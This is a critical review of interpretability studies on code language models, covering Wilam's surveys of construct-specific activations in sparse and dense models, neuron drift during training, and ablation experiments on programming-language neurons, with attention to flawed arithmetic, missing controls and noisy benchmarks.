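The model has about 0.4 billion parameters, according to OpenAI's model card, *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*. Wilam used 63,800 programs to survey 106 concepts in it, 43 constructs and 63 builtins. The survey covered nine settings, combining three values of ε (0.001, 0.1 and 0.5) with three of C (20%, 50% and 80%). Every concept had a non-empty set A at all nine settings, and Wilam reports that the ranking of concepts by concept fraction was stable across them.

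Checker prompts exist for only 58 of the 106, covering 24 constructs and 34 builtins. Wilam treats the 19 constructs without a keyword, such as assignments and additions, as the most conceptual tier because they have no token to react to. Wilam did not test this assumption. An addition has a plus sign, and `"a + b"` inside a string would work as a checker prompt for it.

For the testable concepts, the average fractions at C = 80% are small.

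| Threshold ε | Constructs | Builtins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.3% | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 8.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 9.8% | 0.3% |

Constructs do better than builtins at every setting. This makes sense because the word `print` nearly always means the function `print`, so a model gains little by separating the two. The method also widens the gap because, as Wilam points out, intersecting across many constructs removes whatever `print` does in a particular context. But even for constructs, over 90% of an average set A also responds to the bare keyword.

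C makes almost no difference at the two higher thresholds. At ε = 0.5, the average for constructs falls only from 9.9% to 9.8% as C goes from 20% to 80%, which implies that few coordinates respond to the bare word about half the time. At ε = 0.001, the same change raises the average from 1.6% to 8.3%. Wilam describes ε = 0.001 with C = 80% as the most aggressive setting, but almost any nonzero value exceeds a threshold of 0.001, so passing it means little.

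The abstract gives a much larger figure than these averages, with up to 62.5% of the most strongly active coordinates being concept-only. This figure comes from layer 5 at ε = 0.5 and C = 80%.

| Group | Members | Coordinates in A, summed over members | Shared with B | Concept-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-statement constructs | 6 | 16 | 6 | 10 (62.5%) |
| Other constructs with keywords | 18 | 55 | 23 | 32 (58.2%) |
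| Builtins | 34 | 36 | 36 | 0 (0%) |

The 62.5% is 10 of 16 coordinates, totaled over six constructs. Reclassifying one coordinate would move it by about 6 percentage points, so the difference between 62.5% and 58.2% is not meaningful. If the 9.8% average weights each layer equally, and the constructs' average at layer 5 is close to their pooled 59%, that layer accounts for about 7.4 of the 9.8 points. The other seven layers would then have hardly any concept-only coordinates at this threshold.

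These sets are tiny, at about three of 2,048 coordinates per construct, but some of those coordinates may not be specific to the construct. The shared column works out at roughly one coordinate per member in every group (6 for 6, 23 for 18, 36 for 34). A single coordinate that is active on all code, including the checker prompts, would produce this pattern. The totals can't show whether it is the same coordinate each time, but the masks that Wilam released could.

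### Six constructs that cluster together

Wilam then compared the concepts' sets using the Jaccard index, which is the size of two sets' intersection divided by the size of their union. Six constructs with little in common in meaning grouped together: `import`, `from … import`, `break`, `continue`, `pass` and `assert`. Wilam attributes this to each being a single statement with no nested body, and concludes that the model organises constructs by computational structure.

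The six form a single cluster at layer 3 when the clustering tree is cut into four. At later layers, including layer 5, they remain closer to each other than to other concepts but fall into at least two branches. They also have the highest concept fractions at the lowest threshold, with 30.4% at layer 5 compared with 9.0% for the other constructs with keywords, but this difference almost disappears at the highest threshold.

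Wilam's own list contains a counterexample to this explanation. Like `assert total`, `return total` is a single statement with no nested body, yet Wilam groups `Return` with the constructs that "require bodies, targets, or structural dependencies". `assert` also requires an expression to check, which is surely a dependency of the same sort. Either the six constructs share a narrower property, or the grouping partly reflects how the prompts were built.

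All six constructs can end a program with their keyword at or near the last token. When `break`, `continue` or `pass` comes last, the keyword is the last token, and an `import` ends a word or two after its keyword. A loop's keyword is always at least a line or so earlier. Since Wilam records only the last token, the six constructs may stand out simply because their keywords are close to it. Padding weakens this effect when it puts unrelated code after the construct, but only some programs are padded.

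### Which pairs did the survey include?

Wilam describes the survey as covering every combination of 43 constructs and 63 builtins and gives the total as 1,276, but the correct total is 2,709. The number of programs, 63,800, is 50 times 1,276, so the survey included fewer than half of the possible pairs, with an average of about 30 builtins per construct.

The number of pairs matters because each additional pair can eliminate more coordinates. If `for` went through 60 intersections and `import` through 10, the set for `import` would keep more coordinates unrelated to importing, and those might well count as concept-only. Some constructs are awkward to pair with anything. A loop over a `range` is easy to write, but it's much less clear what applying `break` or `import` to a `range` would mean. If the six clustered constructs had unusually few pairings, that alone could have raised their fractions.

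The survey's dataset card on Hugging Face gives the same figure of 1,276 but doesn't list the missing pairs. However, the files label every program with its construct and builtin, so counting the pairs for each construct would take minutes. A fair comparison would then pick the same number of pairs at random for every construct, intersect them, and repeat the process several times.

### What can survive an intersection

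Wilam argues that a non-empty A is evidence of dedicated circuitry, because the intersection of random sets of the same density would soon be empty. The arithmetic is right. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model was built so that about a quarter of the values at each such point are nonzero. If each context activated a random quarter of 2,048 coordinates, the expected number of coordinates left in the intersection after n contexts would be 2,048 × 0.25ⁿ, which is 2 after five contexts and 0.5 after six.

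We should not expect a model's activity on two Python programs to be independent. A coordinate that is active on all Python code survives any number of intersections for every construct in the survey, so a non-empty intersection A rules out only that the activity is random. A more useful comparison would intersect the same number of pairs drawn from different constructs, such as `for` with `list`, `import` with `len` and `while` with `range`. Coordinates that survive this mixture respond to code in general, and only the excess in A could be specific to the loop.

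Subtracting B removes coordinates that are also active on checker prompts, but this separates a construct only from its own bare keyword, not from other constructs. In the invented example, coordinate 4 might be active at the end of any indented block, including those of loops, functions and classes. It would be absent from B, because the checker prompts are mostly one-line assignments, comments and `print` calls, so it would count as concept-only for all three constructs. Gao and colleagues found a roughly similar coordinate in a related model. It is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. A survey of that model could list it as concept-only for several constructs, although it tracks whether a colon is due.

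To test whether a set of coordinates is specific to one construct, such as the `for` loop, a researcher would instead need to subtract every coordinate that is also active for `while`, `if`, `import` and the other constructs, and see what is left. The clustering analysis compares constructs, but it shows which sets overlap, not how much of each set is unique.

The threshold is also a problem because it discards the sign, and in this model positive and negative values of the same unit can mean different things. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, give the example of a hidden MLP neuron whose most positive values occur on the keyword `for` and most negative values on the builtin `sorted`. A cut-off on absolute values would merge the two. Similarly, a coordinate that is positive on real loops and negative on the word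 "for" in a string would separate them perfectly, yet Wilam's method would label it shared. The threshold can also discard meaningful differences in size. Gao and colleagues describe a unit with three distinct levels, for positions outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, which an active-or-inactive record can't keep apart. These errors make the survey miss real concept coordinates, so the concept fraction can be too low as well as too high.

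### Where the prompts end

The last token is also a problem for the contrast between real constructs and checker prompts. The checker prompt `msg = "for break results"` ends with a quotation mark, and `x = 42 # break` ends inside a comment. A program with a real loop usually ends in the loop's body or in the padding after it. Wilam doesn't report matching the final tokens of the two sets. A coordinate that is active at the end of ordinary statements but not at the end of strings or comments would therefore count as concept-only for many constructs, even though it wouldn't distinguish any of them from an assignment such as `x = 5`.

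The two sets may also differ in how familiar they are to the model. Lin and colleagues found that comments, variable names and strings in ordinary Python datasets contain words that this model never saw in training, and that these words produced uninterpretable results. They replaced the unfamiliar text before labelling the model's neurons. Wilam's checker prompts consist largely of comments, names and strings. Wilam filtered the real programs by how well the model predicted them but describes no such filter for the checker prompts. Some coordinates may therefore be inactive on a checker prompt because the text is unfamiliar to the model rather than because the loop is missing.

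The researcher could easily address both problems by ending every program in both sets with the same neutral line, such as `x = 1`, and keeping only pairs of prompts with similar prediction error. This would weaken the signal somewhat, since a model may retain little information about a finished loop. Vasson and colleagues, who probed for the roles of variables, found that a shift of a few tokens could turn a near-chance result into a good one. The best design probably records the same token at several matched positions.

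### Python and Rust in two dense models

The July survey moves to two dense models, whose weights are mostly nonzero: Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with 28 layers, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, with 32. In each model, Wilam measured 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts, all with keywords that can also appear outside their role. Rust is a useful comparison for Python because it does many of the same jobs with different syntax, such as marking blocks with braces instead of indentation.

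The transferred method no longer included a sensitivity check. At ε = 0.001 nearly every coordinate passed, at 0.1 the concept fractions were close to zero, and differences appeared only at 0.5, so Wilam used 0.5 throughout. The July results therefore depend on a single threshold that Wilam chose because it showed differences.

The main result is that the two models rank concepts similarly, with a rank correlation ρ of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust (1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones). Wilam concludes that the task determines which concepts get dedicated circuitry. The group averages help to show why the rankings agree. Wilam calls one group "modular", and in Python it contains the six single-statement constructs.

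| Group | Python, Qwen | Python, DeepSeek | Rust, Qwen | Rust, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular keywords | 31.4% | 14.4% | 29.4% | 26.4% |
| Other constructs | 9.0% | 15.1% | 22.2% | 21.3% |
| Builtins or library objects | 2.4% | 6.0% | 20.0% | 18.5% |

In Python, 34 of the 58 concepts are builtins, and builtins score low in both models. If all 34 builtins scored below all 24 constructs in both models, and the order within each group were random, the expected correlation would be about 0.73, higher than the 0.638 that Wilam found. The Python result is therefore compatible with no agreement between the models on which constructs are most concept-specific. The averages also suggest a lack of agreement, since the modular group leads by more than three to one in Qwen but trails slightly in DeepSeek. A correlation over the 24 constructs alone would be much more informative.

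The Rust result is more convincing. The three groups have similar averages in both models, so differences between them can't explain as much of the 0.673. Some of the agreement may still come from the prompts, because both models received programs built in the same way. If the real and checker prompts for a keyword end in very different tokens, that keyword will score high in both models.

Wilam also reports that Rust concepts have two to three times the concept fraction of Python concepts: 21.5% against 7.4% in Qwen, and 20.1% against 9.7% in DeepSeek. It proposes that Rust's stricter syntax makes every construct more distinctive. However, most of the gap comes from the last row of the table, which compares Python's builtins with Rust's library types and traits, and these are not obviously comparable. Without that row, the averages in Qwen are 14.6% for Python and 24.3% for Rust, a ratio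 of about 1.7, and the ratio in DeepSeek is about 1.5. Rust still leads, and some individual constructs differ widely in Qwen (the fraction for `return` is 7.2 times as high in Rust, and for `for` loops 5.1 times), but "two to three times" overstates the average difference for constructs.

### Where the models put their constructs

The average concept fraction peaks later in Qwen than in DeepSeek. In Qwen it peaks around layer 19 for Python and layer 17 for Rust, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. In DeepSeek it peaks at layers 6 to 7 for both languages, about a fifth of the way through. Wilam gives the gap as 12 to 13 layers in both languages, but the Rust peaks are 10 to 11 layers apart.

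If that is right, engineers who find the loop coordinates in one model can't expect them at the same depth in another. It would also complicate earlier claims about where models handle syntax. Yin and colleagues found that probes predicted syntax-tree nodes most accurately from the earliest layers, less accurately from the middle ones, and better again towards the end. Wilam presents the July result as a test of such claims and concludes that the location depends on the model.

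A probe's accuracy shows where the information is available, while the concept fraction shows where the strongly active coordinates are least likely to respond to the bare keyword. The two can therefore peak in different places in the same model.

A more basic reason to doubt the DeepSeek peak at layers 6 to 7 is that A may have hardly any members there. Wilam reports that, for the six single-statement Python constructs, DeepSeek's sets are nearly empty until layers 10 to 12 and then grow steadily. A fraction with such a small denominator can be high by chance, as with the 10 out of 16. Qwen's late layers have the opposite problem, with A approaching the full width of the layer. MLP outputs differ in scale between layers and between models, so a fixed cut-off of 0.5 is stricter in some than in others. Keeping, say, the top 5% of coordinates in every layer would show whether the two peaks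 reflect how the models process code or only how large their activations are.

The six constructs also stand out in how their sets grow with depth. In Qwen, their sets spike in size early, at layers 2 to 3, and they are the only ones of the 58 Python concepts that Wilam's classification labels as two-phase. Finding the same six in a new model is unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't explain why they belong together, since programs that end in `break` or `pass` would have the same peculiarity in every model.

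### Sharing between languages and the Rust cluster

Wilam matched seven kinds of construct across Python and Rust, including iteration, branching and function definition, to test whether a model uses the same coordinates for each kind in both languages. Overlap is the number of coordinates shared by the two concept-only sets, divided by the size of the smaller set and averaged over layers. In DeepSeek, it ranges from 14.9% for function definitions to 52.5% for iteration, with a mean of 38.7%. In Qwen, it ranges from 3.8% for function definitions to 34.0% for iteration, with a mean of 19.9%. The seven kinds rank similarly in both models, with a rank correlation of about 0.79.

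Wilam counts a pair as shared if the overlap exceeds 10%, which is true of every pair except function definitions in Qwen. But the comparison doesn't show that a 10% overlap is more than chance. If a model's set for Rust loops contains 30% of all coordinates, a random set for Python will overlap with it by about 30%. DeepSeek's overlaps might be larger simply because its sets are larger. The comparison lacks a control with mismatched pairs, such as Python's `for` and Rust's `struct`. If matched constructs overlap much more than mismatched ones, the model has loop coordinates that are at least partly independent of the language, which would be good evidence for a concept of a loop beyond its spelling.

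Wilam's most surprising claim is that some of Rust's types and traits form a semantic group in Qwen that the surface of the code doesn't reveal. A trait defines abilities that a type can have; `Copy`, for instance, marks values that the program can duplicate freely. At layer 14, nine concepts have strongly overlapping sets: `Enum`, `Send`, `Option`, `Iterator`, `Copy`, `Eq`, `Drop`, `Debug` and `ToString`. Their mean Jaccard index is 0.535, against 0.112 for random groups of nine, and none of the usual syntactic categories contains all of them.

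An overlap of 0.535 is large, and the nine evidently have something in common. The reported p-value (below 0.001) is much weaker evidence than it looks, because Wilam found the groups by clustering these sets and then tested them on the same sets. Clustering puts similar items together, so even in random data the resulting groups would tend to overlap more than groups drawn at random. Despite this advantage, two of the four groups were only marginally significant, and one was indistinguishable from chance.

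The cluster's membership is also odd, because `Display`, `Hash` and `Default` are also traits but fall into a different group, with `Struct`, `Let` and `Return`. `Debug` and `Display` both turn a value into text, and Rust programmers routinely use `Hash` and `Eq` together, so a model that grouped these words by their role in the type system should have kept them together. Wilam did not detect the cluster in DeepSeek. A fair test would fix the list of traits from the Rust documentation in advance and measure their overlap on new prompts.

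### Small sets, readable constructs

Neither survey can establish compactness from set size alone. Wilam's probes on Qwen succeeded even for constructs whose concept-only sets were tiny, which means much of the information must lie outside those sets, in values below the survey's 0.5 threshold for activity.

For each of the 276 pairs among 24 constructs, Wilam also compared the similarity of the two probes' directions with the overlap of the two sets. The correlation was highest at layer 20 of 28, where r = 0.645. At that layer, the overlap of the sets accounts for about two fifths of the variation in the probes' similarity (r² = 0.42). The thresholded sets thus capture some of how Qwen distinguishes constructs but miss much of it.

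Like the survey results, the probes' accuracy could reflect differences in how the prompts end. This is fairly likely, because accuracy is nearly perfect even in the very first layers, before the model has done much computation. The probes' accuracy is therefore an upper bound on how well Qwen separates constructs from keywords, and it might be considerably lower on prompts with matching endings.

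If only three coordinates exceed a threshold, they could be the whole representation of a concept or just its largest values. Even the larger sets vary a lot in size. At the layers where Wilam ablated them, the concept-only sets had 44 coordinates for `for` and 473 for `try`. The concept fraction doesn't show how large a set is, since 3 coordinates out of 4 and 300 out of 400 both give 75%. A more direct test would be to train one probe on the concept-only coordinates and another on all the rest. If the second does as well as the first, the concept isn't confined to the small set, however selective its members are.

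### Sets that change during training

A third survey, Wilam's *Representational drift in a code model* (November 2026), fixes several of these faults. It measures 147,456 hidden MLP neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B across 169 Python constructs and builtins. For each neuron, Wilam takes the average standardised activation where the construct's token plays its role and subtracts the average where the same token appears outside that role. This keeps the sign and size of the response and needs no fixed cut-off. Wilam calls the 5% of neurons that respond most to a construct its carriers. When Wilam drew the whole collection of prompts twice, the carriers overlapped by a median of 84% between the two draws, so the sets are reproducible.

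The distribution of responses can show whether a construct is compact, but the size of its set can't, because every set has 7,373 members by design. At the earliest checkpoint, the top 5% of neurons held half of the total squared response for 167 of the 169 constructs, and less than half for the other two, `for` and `import`. If the responses followed a bell curve, the top 5% would hold only 22 to 28%, depending on whether negative responses count. The responses are more concentrated than chance would make them, but half of the total is still spread over the other 140,000 neurons.

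Wilam then followed the sets through training, from 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and found that they never settled. Only 14% of the carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end, although the model's prediction error at the positions each construct governs had levelled off long before and probes could still identify the constructs with about 99.8% accuracy. By the end, removing the old carriers did no clearly greater damage than removing random neurons, but removing the current carriers did. Neurons that left a set came back at a later checkpoint 57% of the time, against 17% for comparable neurons. Wilam concludes that each construct has a lasting pool of suitable neurons and that the carriers at any moment are a changing sample from it.

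The pool of neurons counts against the strong version of the hypothesis, that an engineer can find the loop neurons once and rely on them from then on. Further training would make a list of those neurons out of date, even if the model still handled loops the same way.

The November survey also gives evidence on whether carriers belong to the keyword or the construct. OpenCoder has two different tokens for `for`, one for loops at the start of a line and one for indented loops. If the carriers belonged to the loop itself, the two tokens should share nearly all of them. Early in training, the overlap was 44% of the maximum possible given how reproducible the sets are, and by the end it was 59%. Across the twelve constructs with two such tokens, the final overlap ranged from 44% for `match` to 71% for `try`, and all twelve had risen since the first checkpoint. The carriers become more specific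 to the construct during training, but after training on two trillion tokens, a good part of each set still depends on which token introduces the construct.

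## Ablation: what the model loses when the neurons are switched off

Ablation can test whether a model needs the neurons that a survey picks out. In code models, researchers have mostly used it to study whole programming languages. A language is a coarser concept than a `for` loop, but every file is already labelled by language, and it is easy to check whether an ablated model still writes working Java.

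### Neurons for Python, neurons for Java

Kargaran and colleagues looked for language neurons with LAPE, short for language activation probability entropy, a measure that other researchers had developed for natural languages. They gave two models up to 50,000 files in each of eleven languages (C, C++, C#, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust), plus English Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, p_z is how often its value is above zero on text in language z. Dividing p_z by its sum over all twelve languages gives p′_z, and

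LAPE = − Σ p′_z log p′_z

where the sum runs over the languages. The entropy is 0 for a neuron that is active in only one language and log 12, about 2.48, for a neuron that is equally active in all of them. Kargaran and colleagues kept neurons with low entropy that were also active more than about half the time in at least one language. They took the same number for each language, about 400.

Low entropy doesn't quite mean that a neuron belongs to one language, as an invented example shows.

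| How often the neuron is active | LAPE |
|---|---|
| 60% in Python, 5% in each of the other eleven | 1.84 |
| 60% in Java and in C#, 5% in each of the other ten | 1.77 |
| 60% in all twelve | 2.48 |

The neuron that Java and C# share has lower entropy than the neuron for Python alone, so LAPE ranks it as more specific. Ablating it would harm the model's performance on both Java and C#.

Kargaran and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero and measured the change in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, ablating a language's 400 neurons raised perplexity noticeably on that language and hardly at all on the others. Removing more neurons widened this gap for most languages, but it stayed small for C#, Java, C++ and HTML. C# and Java are the two languages whose programs this model represents most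 like equivalent programs in other languages, so shared neurons are a plausible explanation.

The results supported the hypothesis less in CodeLlama 7B, the more heavily code-trained of the two models. No programming language had neurons with a large effect specific to it, and removing more than 12,500 neurons sometimes hurt the model more in other languages than in the targeted one. Only English had clearly separate neurons. Kargaran and colleagues suspect that CodeLlama's long final stage of training on code made its languages share neurons, though they say this needs testing in other models.

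The few neurons that LAPE assigned to only one programming language were mostly in the top three layers, just before the model picks its next token. Ablating them could plausibly stop a model from writing Rust syntax while leaving intact any information it encodes about what Rust programs do.

### Choosing neurons by their effect on the loss

Yin and colleagues tried LAPE on Llama 3.1 8B with five languages, found that it didn't pick out language-specific neurons, and designed a replacement. Their Programming Language Specialization (PLS) score for neuron n and language L is

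PLS(n, L) = E[ |activation| × |gradient| ]

averaged over code samples in L. The gradient is the rate at which the model's prediction error changes as the neuron's activation changes. Multiplying it by the activation gives a straight-line estimate of how much the error would change if the activation went to zero. PLS is therefore a forecast of the ablation result, whereas LAPE ignores whether later layers use the neuron at all. The absolute values discard the sign, so a neuron whose removal would help the model can score as high as one whose removal would hurt.

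A neuron counts as specific to its highest-scoring language if that score is at least 1.5 times the next highest. Yin and colleagues ranked the neurons that met this threshold by their highest score and kept the top 1%. They set each language's neurons to zero and had the model attempt HumanEval-X, a benchmark with the same programming problems in several languages. They measured performance by pass@3, the share of problems for which at least one of three attempts passes every test. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

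Without ablation, Llama scored 47.6% in C++, 49.4% in Java, 46.3% in Python, 34.8% in Go and 40.9% in JavaScript. Each cell shows the percentage change from those scores, first after ablating the selected neurons and then after ablating the random ones.

| Llama 3.1 8B: neurons ablated | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ (2,290) | −85.9 / −34.6 | −35.8 / −14.8 | +3.9 / −21.0 | −28.1 / −29.8 | −23.9 / −38.8 |
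| Java (1,008) | −9.0 / −24.3 | −44.4 / +3.7 | −2.6 / −1.3 | +1.6 / −21.1 | +11.9 / −10.4 |
| Python (4,656) | −38.5 / −23.1 | −25.9 / −18.5 | −82.9 / −18.4 | −22.8 / −10.5 | −77.6 / −8.9 |
| Go (315) | −19.2 / −10.3 | 0.0 / +8.6 | −3.9 / +3.9 | −87.7 / −5.3 | +7.5 / +4.5 |
| All languages (12,087) | −100 / −69.2 | −100 / −66.7 | −100 / −53.9 | −100 / −77.1 | −100 / −69.7 |

Ablating the 1,148 JavaScript-specific neurons cut the JavaScript score by 43.3%, compared with 1.5% for random neurons, and slightly improved the Python score. The table's last row shows a set of neurons that scored high in every language.

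Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a code-trained model with about three times as many neurons.

| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: neurons ablated | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ (1,931) | −49.2 / −7.7 | −23.8 / −0.8 | −10.3 / +0.8 | −17.1 / −0.9 | −13.0 / −0.6 |
| Java (1,809) | −6.2 / +0.8 | −47.6 / −6.4 | −4.8 / −1.6 | −12.8 / +0.9 | 0.0 / −0.6 |
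| Python (9,400) | −5.4 / −19.2 | −20.9 / −22.2 | −42.9 / −28.6 | −4.3 / −27.3 | −1.2 / −16.1 |
| Go (6,110) | −4.6 / −11.5 | −13.5 / −14.3 | −7.1 / −12.7 | −94.0 / −18.7 | −6.2 / −9.9 |
| JavaScript (1,463) | −10.0 / −0.8 | −3.2 / +0.8 | −11.9 / 0.0 | −1.7 / −0.9 | −18.6 / −3.7 |
| All languages (27,086) | −100 / −67.7 | −100 / −63.5 | −100 / −60.3 | −100 / −69.2 | −100 / −49.1 |

In both models, switching off each language's neurons hurt performance in that language more than switching off random neurons did, usually by a wide margin. In Llama, for example, switching off the 1,008 Java neurons, 0.07% of the total, lowered the Java score by 44.4%. The Python and Go scores hardly changed, and the C++ score fell less than it did when random neurons were switched off.

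Other sets are much less specific. Switching off the C++ neurons also lowers Java performance, by 35.8% in Llama and 23.8% in Qwen, although removing the Java neurons has little effect on C++. In Llama, removing the Python neurons lowers JavaScript performance by 77.6%, almost as much as it lowers Python's. Yin and colleagues suggest this is because C++ and Java share C-style syntax, and Python and JavaScript are both dynamically typed scripting languages. But in Qwen, removing the Python neurons barely affects JavaScript, so these similarities can't be the whole explanation.

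The selection rule may also be part of the explanation. A neuron that scores 1.5 for Python and 1.0 for JavaScript counts as Python-specific, even though switching it off is predicted to harm JavaScript two thirds as much as Python. With 4,656 such neurons, the total harm to JavaScript could easily exceed the harm from switching off JavaScript's own, smaller set. A stricter ratio would presumably select neurons more specific to one language, but the sets would be smaller and probably have less effect.

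### Noise in 164 problems

Each score for random ablation comes from a single set of randomly chosen neurons, with no error bars. The scores are consistent with a benchmark of 164 problems (47.56% is 78 of them). If each problem were an independent coin toss, a score near 50% would have a standard deviation of about 6 problems, or 8% of the score. Two runs on the same problems should differ by less than this suggests, because the same problems tend to be hard in both runs. Even so, Llama solved 81 Java problems with all its neurons working and 88 with 315 random neurons switched off.

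The choice of random neurons seems to add even more noise. In every language except Java, ablating 4,656 random neurons in Llama did less harm than ablating 2,290. The JavaScript score fell by 8.9% with the larger set and by 38.8% with the smaller one. One explanation is that a few neurons matter enormously. If the random neurons were sampled evenly from the whole model, a set of 2,290 would include about 20 of the 12,087 neurons that support every language, and the damage might depend on which 20.

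A single random figure for Llama could therefore be off by as much as 30 percentage points. In that model, switching off a language's selected neurons harms that language by 42 to 82 points more than switching off random ones, and switching off Python neurons harms JavaScript by 69 points more, so these results hold up. Switching off C++ neurons harms Java by only 21 points more than the random figure in Llama, but the excess is 23 points in Qwen, where the random figures are steadier, which makes the effect harder to dismiss. Small changes, such as the 11.9% improvement in JavaScript when Java neurons are switched off, are not worth explaining.

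A study of English grammar has better controls. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested seven language models on 67 grammatical phenomena, each time ablating the 1% of units that responded most to the phenomenon. Accuracy fell by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% when random units were ablated. The comparison used four random draws and 95% confidence intervals. The average drop ranged from 0.76% to 20.91% across models.

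Random ablation did far more damage in the programming experiment, where removing 0.88% of Llama's neurons at random cut each score by more than half. This is probably partly because the tasks differ. In the grammar test, the model judges a sentence, while a program can fail because of one wrong token. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time will write 100 correct tokens in a row only 37% of the time. Slight general damage therefore causes large drops in pass@3, so the size of a drop is a poor measure of how much of a language a set of neurons carries.

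Pass@3 also doesn't show whether a program failed because it had invalid Java syntax, switched to C++, or used the wrong algorithm. Sorting the failed programs into these groups would show much more about what the neurons do.

### When ablating "Java neurons" improves Java

The LAPE results from Yin and colleagues look very different, even with the same model and benchmark. This table shows how switching off each language's neurons affects that language in Llama.

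| Language | LAPE neurons | Change | PLS neurons | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,549 | −3.6% | 2,290 | −85.9% |
| Java | 1,693 | +4.3% | 1,008 | −44.4% |
| Python | 2,752 | −7.7% | 4,656 | −82.9% |
| Go | 1,260 | −2.6% | 315 | −87.7% |
| JavaScript | 1,994 | +15.2% | 1,148 | −43.3% |

Ablating LAPE's Java neurons raised the Java score slightly and the JavaScript score by 21.2%. Ablating its Python neurons hurt performance in each of the other four languages more than in Python. Labels based only on activity statistics would therefore have misdescribed what most of these neurons do.

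The improvements are doubtful, however. The LAPE scores that Yin and colleagues report don't correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 164. The percentage changes do, but only if the intact model had solved 56 problems in C++, 69 in Java, 65 in Python, 39 in Go and 33 in JavaScript, instead of the 78, 81, 76, 57 and 67 that the reported baselines imply. The changes may therefore come from an earlier run with a weaker baseline. If so, the 4.3% gain in Java is three problems, and the 21.2% gain in JavaScript is seven. LAPE still clearly failed to find neurons that matter, but the data give little reason to think that its Java neurons were hurting the model's performance in Java.

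It is harder to explain why Kargaran and colleagues found LAPE neurons with specific effects in the same model. They measured perplexity, which can register a small loss on every token, while a program may still pass its tests after many such losses. They also compared twelve languages, including English and HTML, while Yin and colleagues compared five. A neuron shared by Java and C# would look specific to Java in an experiment without C#. Yin and colleagues did not include C#, so their success in isolating Java doesn't contradict the earlier failure.

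Yin and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on one language at a time, updating only the modules that contain that language's neurons. They compared this with LoRA, a standard method that trains small added matrices. After training on Python, their version scored 46% on Python problems and LoRA scored 42%. Averaged over all five languages, their version also lost less on the languages it hadn't trained on, 2.6% against 7.0%. All the scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 problems per language, so the four-point lead on Python would be two problems. They didn't compare with equally small groups of randomly chosen modules, so the gain may come from changing fewer weights rather than from choosing modules by their neurons.

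### How many components to keep

Researchers running ablation studies also have to choose how large a set to keep, and Kumar and colleagues found that this choice can reverse the conclusion. They measured ten code models' preference for starting a function in Rust, C# or PHP rather than Python. They ranked whole attention heads and MLP layers by how far mean ablation lowered the preference for the target language, kept the top 12 or the top 40, and searched those for a smaller circuit. To test the circuit, they copied its activity from a prompt in the target language into a Python prompt and compared the resulting shift with the shifts from 30 random sets of the same size.

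With 12 components, the circuit beat the random sets in the right direction in 1 of 15 combinations of base model and language, and with 40 components, in 6 of 15. Only CodeLlama 7B with Rust did so at both sizes. The choice of prompts mattered even more. The preference for the tagged language over Python was about 1.6 out of a maximum of 2 on prompts that end where the next word depends on the language. It was about 0.01 on ordinary parallel programs, because the next word there rarely identified the language.

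Twelve components contain many neurons, since each MLP layer has thousands. The result is still a good reason to report ablation effects as a curve over set size. Kargaran and colleagues did this and found that more neurons didn't help for Java or C#. Yin and colleagues used a fixed 1%, so we can't tell from their tables whether a tenth of the Java neurons would have been enough.

### Seven Python constructs in Qwen

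There is much less ablation evidence for single constructs. The main experiment is part of Wilam's July study and covers Python in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Wilam set the survey's concept-only coordinates to zero in a single layer. These coordinates are strongly active on programs with the construct but not on checker prompts. The outcome, Δ, is the change in a target token's log-probability on real constructs relative to the change on matched checker prompts. A negative Δ means ablation lowered the log-probability more on the real construct than on the bare keyword.

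The MLP output in this model has 3,584 coordinates, which gives the shares in the third column.

| Construct | Coordinates ablated | Share of layer | Layer | Δ, selected | Δ, random | Wilam's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Import` | 72 | 2.0% | 21 | −0.054 | −0.007 | pass |
| `Try` | 473 | 13.2% | 20 | −0.053 | +0.066 | pass |
| `While` | 299 | 8.3% | 19 | −0.051 | +0.042 | pass |
| `Assert` | 176 | 4.9% | 18 | −0.032 | +0.004 | pass |
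| `FunctionDef` | 86 | 2.4% | 20 | −0.018 | −0.009 | marginal |
| `For` | 44 | 1.2% | 21 | −0.015 | −0.001 | marginal |
| `Break` | 362 | 10.1% | 19 | −0.032 | −0.066 | fail |

These effects are too small to suggest that the model has lost the ability to handle a construct. Taking natural logarithms, a Δ of −0.054 multiplies a probability by e^−0.054, or 0.947, a relative fall of about 5%. If the checker prompts were unaffected, a probability of 0.90 for the right token would fall to 0.85, and the model would almost always write the same thing. For `for` loops, the relative fall is 1.5%.

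The random results are just as large, ranging from −0.066 to +0.066. Randomly ablating 299 or more coordinates moved Δ by 0.042 to 0.066 in one direction or the other, while ablating 176 or fewer moved it by at most 0.009. `Try` passes partly because its random set happened to raise Δ, and that increase accounts for more than half of the 0.119 gap between the two columns. `Try` would have failed with the same selected coordinates if its random set had behaved like the one for `Break`.

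`Import` has the strongest evidence when compared with the scatter of random sets of similar size, and the evidence for `Assert` is reasonably good. `Try` and `While` are unproven, because their effects are about as large as the random ones. The failure of `Break` is also inconclusive. Wilam attributes it to the rarity of the token, which supposedly makes the model rely on general context, but random variation would explain it equally well. The table gives one random value per construct and no measure of spread. Wilam's repository, *Atlas2x2*, includes the data behind the table. A few hundred more random draws for each construct would take little compute and would settle whether these results differ from chance.

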